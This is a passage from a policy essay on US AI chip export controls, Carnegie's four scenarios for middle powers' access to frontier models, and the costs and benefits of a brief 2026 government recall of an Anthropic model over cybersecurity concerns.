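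| January 2025 | "AI diffusion" rule, with limits on chip exports to most of the world | The Commerce Department announces in May that it will rescind the rule |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Sales stop |
| Summer 2025 | H20 sales may resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Chinese authorities discourage companies from buying |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the faster H200 | Chinese authorities at first hold up imports |

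The H20 shows how a rule can affect training and inference differently. It calculates only about a seventh as fast as an H100, which makes it a poor chip for training, but it reads its memory slightly faster. Generating text often depends more on memory speed, because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. A Chinese company with H20s could therefore serve customers fairly well and still struggle to train its next model. The H200 calculates as fast as an H100 and has more memory, so the January 2026 decision removed much of this difference between training and inference. The controls on Nvidia's newest chips and on advanced chipmaking equipment remained.

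These controls have very probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. China has about a ninth as much compute as the United States, and Huawei produces a small fraction of what Nvidia does. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. But even without the controls, American companies would have spent more on compute than Chinese ones, so the controls cannot account for the whole difference.

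The effect on Chinese models is harder to find. The best of them trail the frontier by a few months. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. People often cite DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as proof that the controls had failed, but it is better evidence of the gap in that rule than of the effect of the stricter one that followed. Chinese companies have also rented restricted chips in other countries and bought smuggled ones. The lag of a few months could mean that the controls worked badly, or that they worked but better methods and distillation made up for part of the loss.

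The controls may also have sped up the growth of China's own chip industry. They gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, much as Britain's export ban had given work to foreign makers of cotton machinery. But Huawei introduced its first large AI training chip in 2019, three years before the main rules, and some of the processors in its later chips came from TSMC through an intermediary. The Chinese government also pushed companies towards domestic chips even when American ones were on sale.

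Bans on finished chips and bans on chipmaking equipment probably have opposing effects on China's chip industry. The first raises demand for Chinese chips, while the second limits how many China can produce. So far the equipment controls seem to matter more, because Chinese manufacturers cannot meet existing demand. If a Chinese EUV machine goes into production, Huawei's years of protection from foreign competition will look much more important, both as a benefit to Huawei and as a loss to Nvidia.

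### Carnegie's four scenarios

How much a country should worry about losing access to AI or chips depends on how fast AI improves and how good the alternatives are. Winter-Levy and his co-authors use these two variables to set out four possible futures for middle powers. They call the second variable the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. They describe Chokepoint World as fast progress with a large gap. Judging by their names, the other three futures match the remaining combinations as follows.

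| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies have found ways to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, so others cannot copy their systems. The United States also keeps its lead in chips. American security agencies then have the means and a motive to limit who can use the best models. Winter-Levy sees the beginnings of this in the events of June.

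If progress is slow and cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones, a country has little reason to build its own and gains most by using AI well. If progress is fast and the gap is small, everyone would have powerful models, and the difficulty would be changing schools, firms and laws quickly enough. If progress is slow and the gap is large, access to the best models would depend on money and alliances, but governments would have time to negotiate or catch up.

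The variables are not fully independent. Measurements of released models suggest that they are closely linked, because the same lag in months means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. If the lag stayed constant, faster progress would therefore move the world from Adopt for Advantage towards Chokepoint World. The world would reach Transform or Die only if followers also shortened their lag.

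Carnegie's main recommendation for countries that cannot tell which future they face is to control something frontier developers need. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes memory chips, yet both countries lost access on 12 June along with everyone else. The cutoff was too short to show whether they could have bargained to regain access, and the Netherlands would hurt its own best company by withholding ASML's machines. Such leverage probably works better for negotiating a long-term agreement than for restoring access to a model at short notice.

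### When is restriction worth it?

The case for restriction depends on using a temporary lead well. If a model can find weaknesses in widely used software, defenders who get it first have a chance to repair the software before attackers can search it too. The flaws that Glasswing partners found suggest that this benefit is real. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of similar ability within 6 to 12 months of June 2026, so defenders had limited time to get ahead.

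A government can also reverse a decision about access to a hosted model. If the danger turns out to be small, the supplier can restore access, as Anthropic did. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, however, nobody can take them back. When officials are unsure how dangerous a model is, a short pause may therefore be reasonable even if it later proves unnecessary.

The June order was a weak example of this reasoning. It lasted 18 days, between 5 and 10 percent of the time Anthropic expected competitors to take to catch up. Anthropic tested the reported technique and found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model beyond the reach of the order, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did little to keep the capability from attackers. The order also took the model away from defenders,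 including the foreign organisations that Anthropic had invited into Glasswing ten days earlier. OpenAI made the same complaint about the limits on GPT-5.6.

Restrictions are less effective when competitors have models that are nearly as good. Tech Brew's *Anthropic's top models are back* reports that a Chinese model matched a top American one on important cybersecurity benchmarks just as the controls ended. Models from developers who are catching up tend to do better on public tests than on private ones, so the Chinese model may not have been as good in practice. But a foreign buyer can still leave an American supplier for a weaker model if it is good enough and less likely to become unavailable.

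This is also the main long-term drawback for the United States. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton School, quoted by Nolan, thinks that acting alone may increase American leverage for a while and then encourage allies to depend less on American AI. Foreign utilities reduced their dependence on American enriched uranium in the 1970s, when they could order from new European plants. Buyers who want the best AI models have fewer alternatives, and switching to a Chinese supplier would replace one dependence with another. Open-weight models make leaving easier, so the United States loses more customers when it restricts access for uses where open models are adequate. Those are often also the uses where it has the least to gain from restricting access.

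The government's handling of the recall made matters worse. It did not publish the order, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with clear standards. A review before release is less disruptive than a recall, but the government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch and still recalled the model. A foreign hospital can plan around a month's delay more easily than around the risk that a model will be withdrawn three days after release, with no explanation required.
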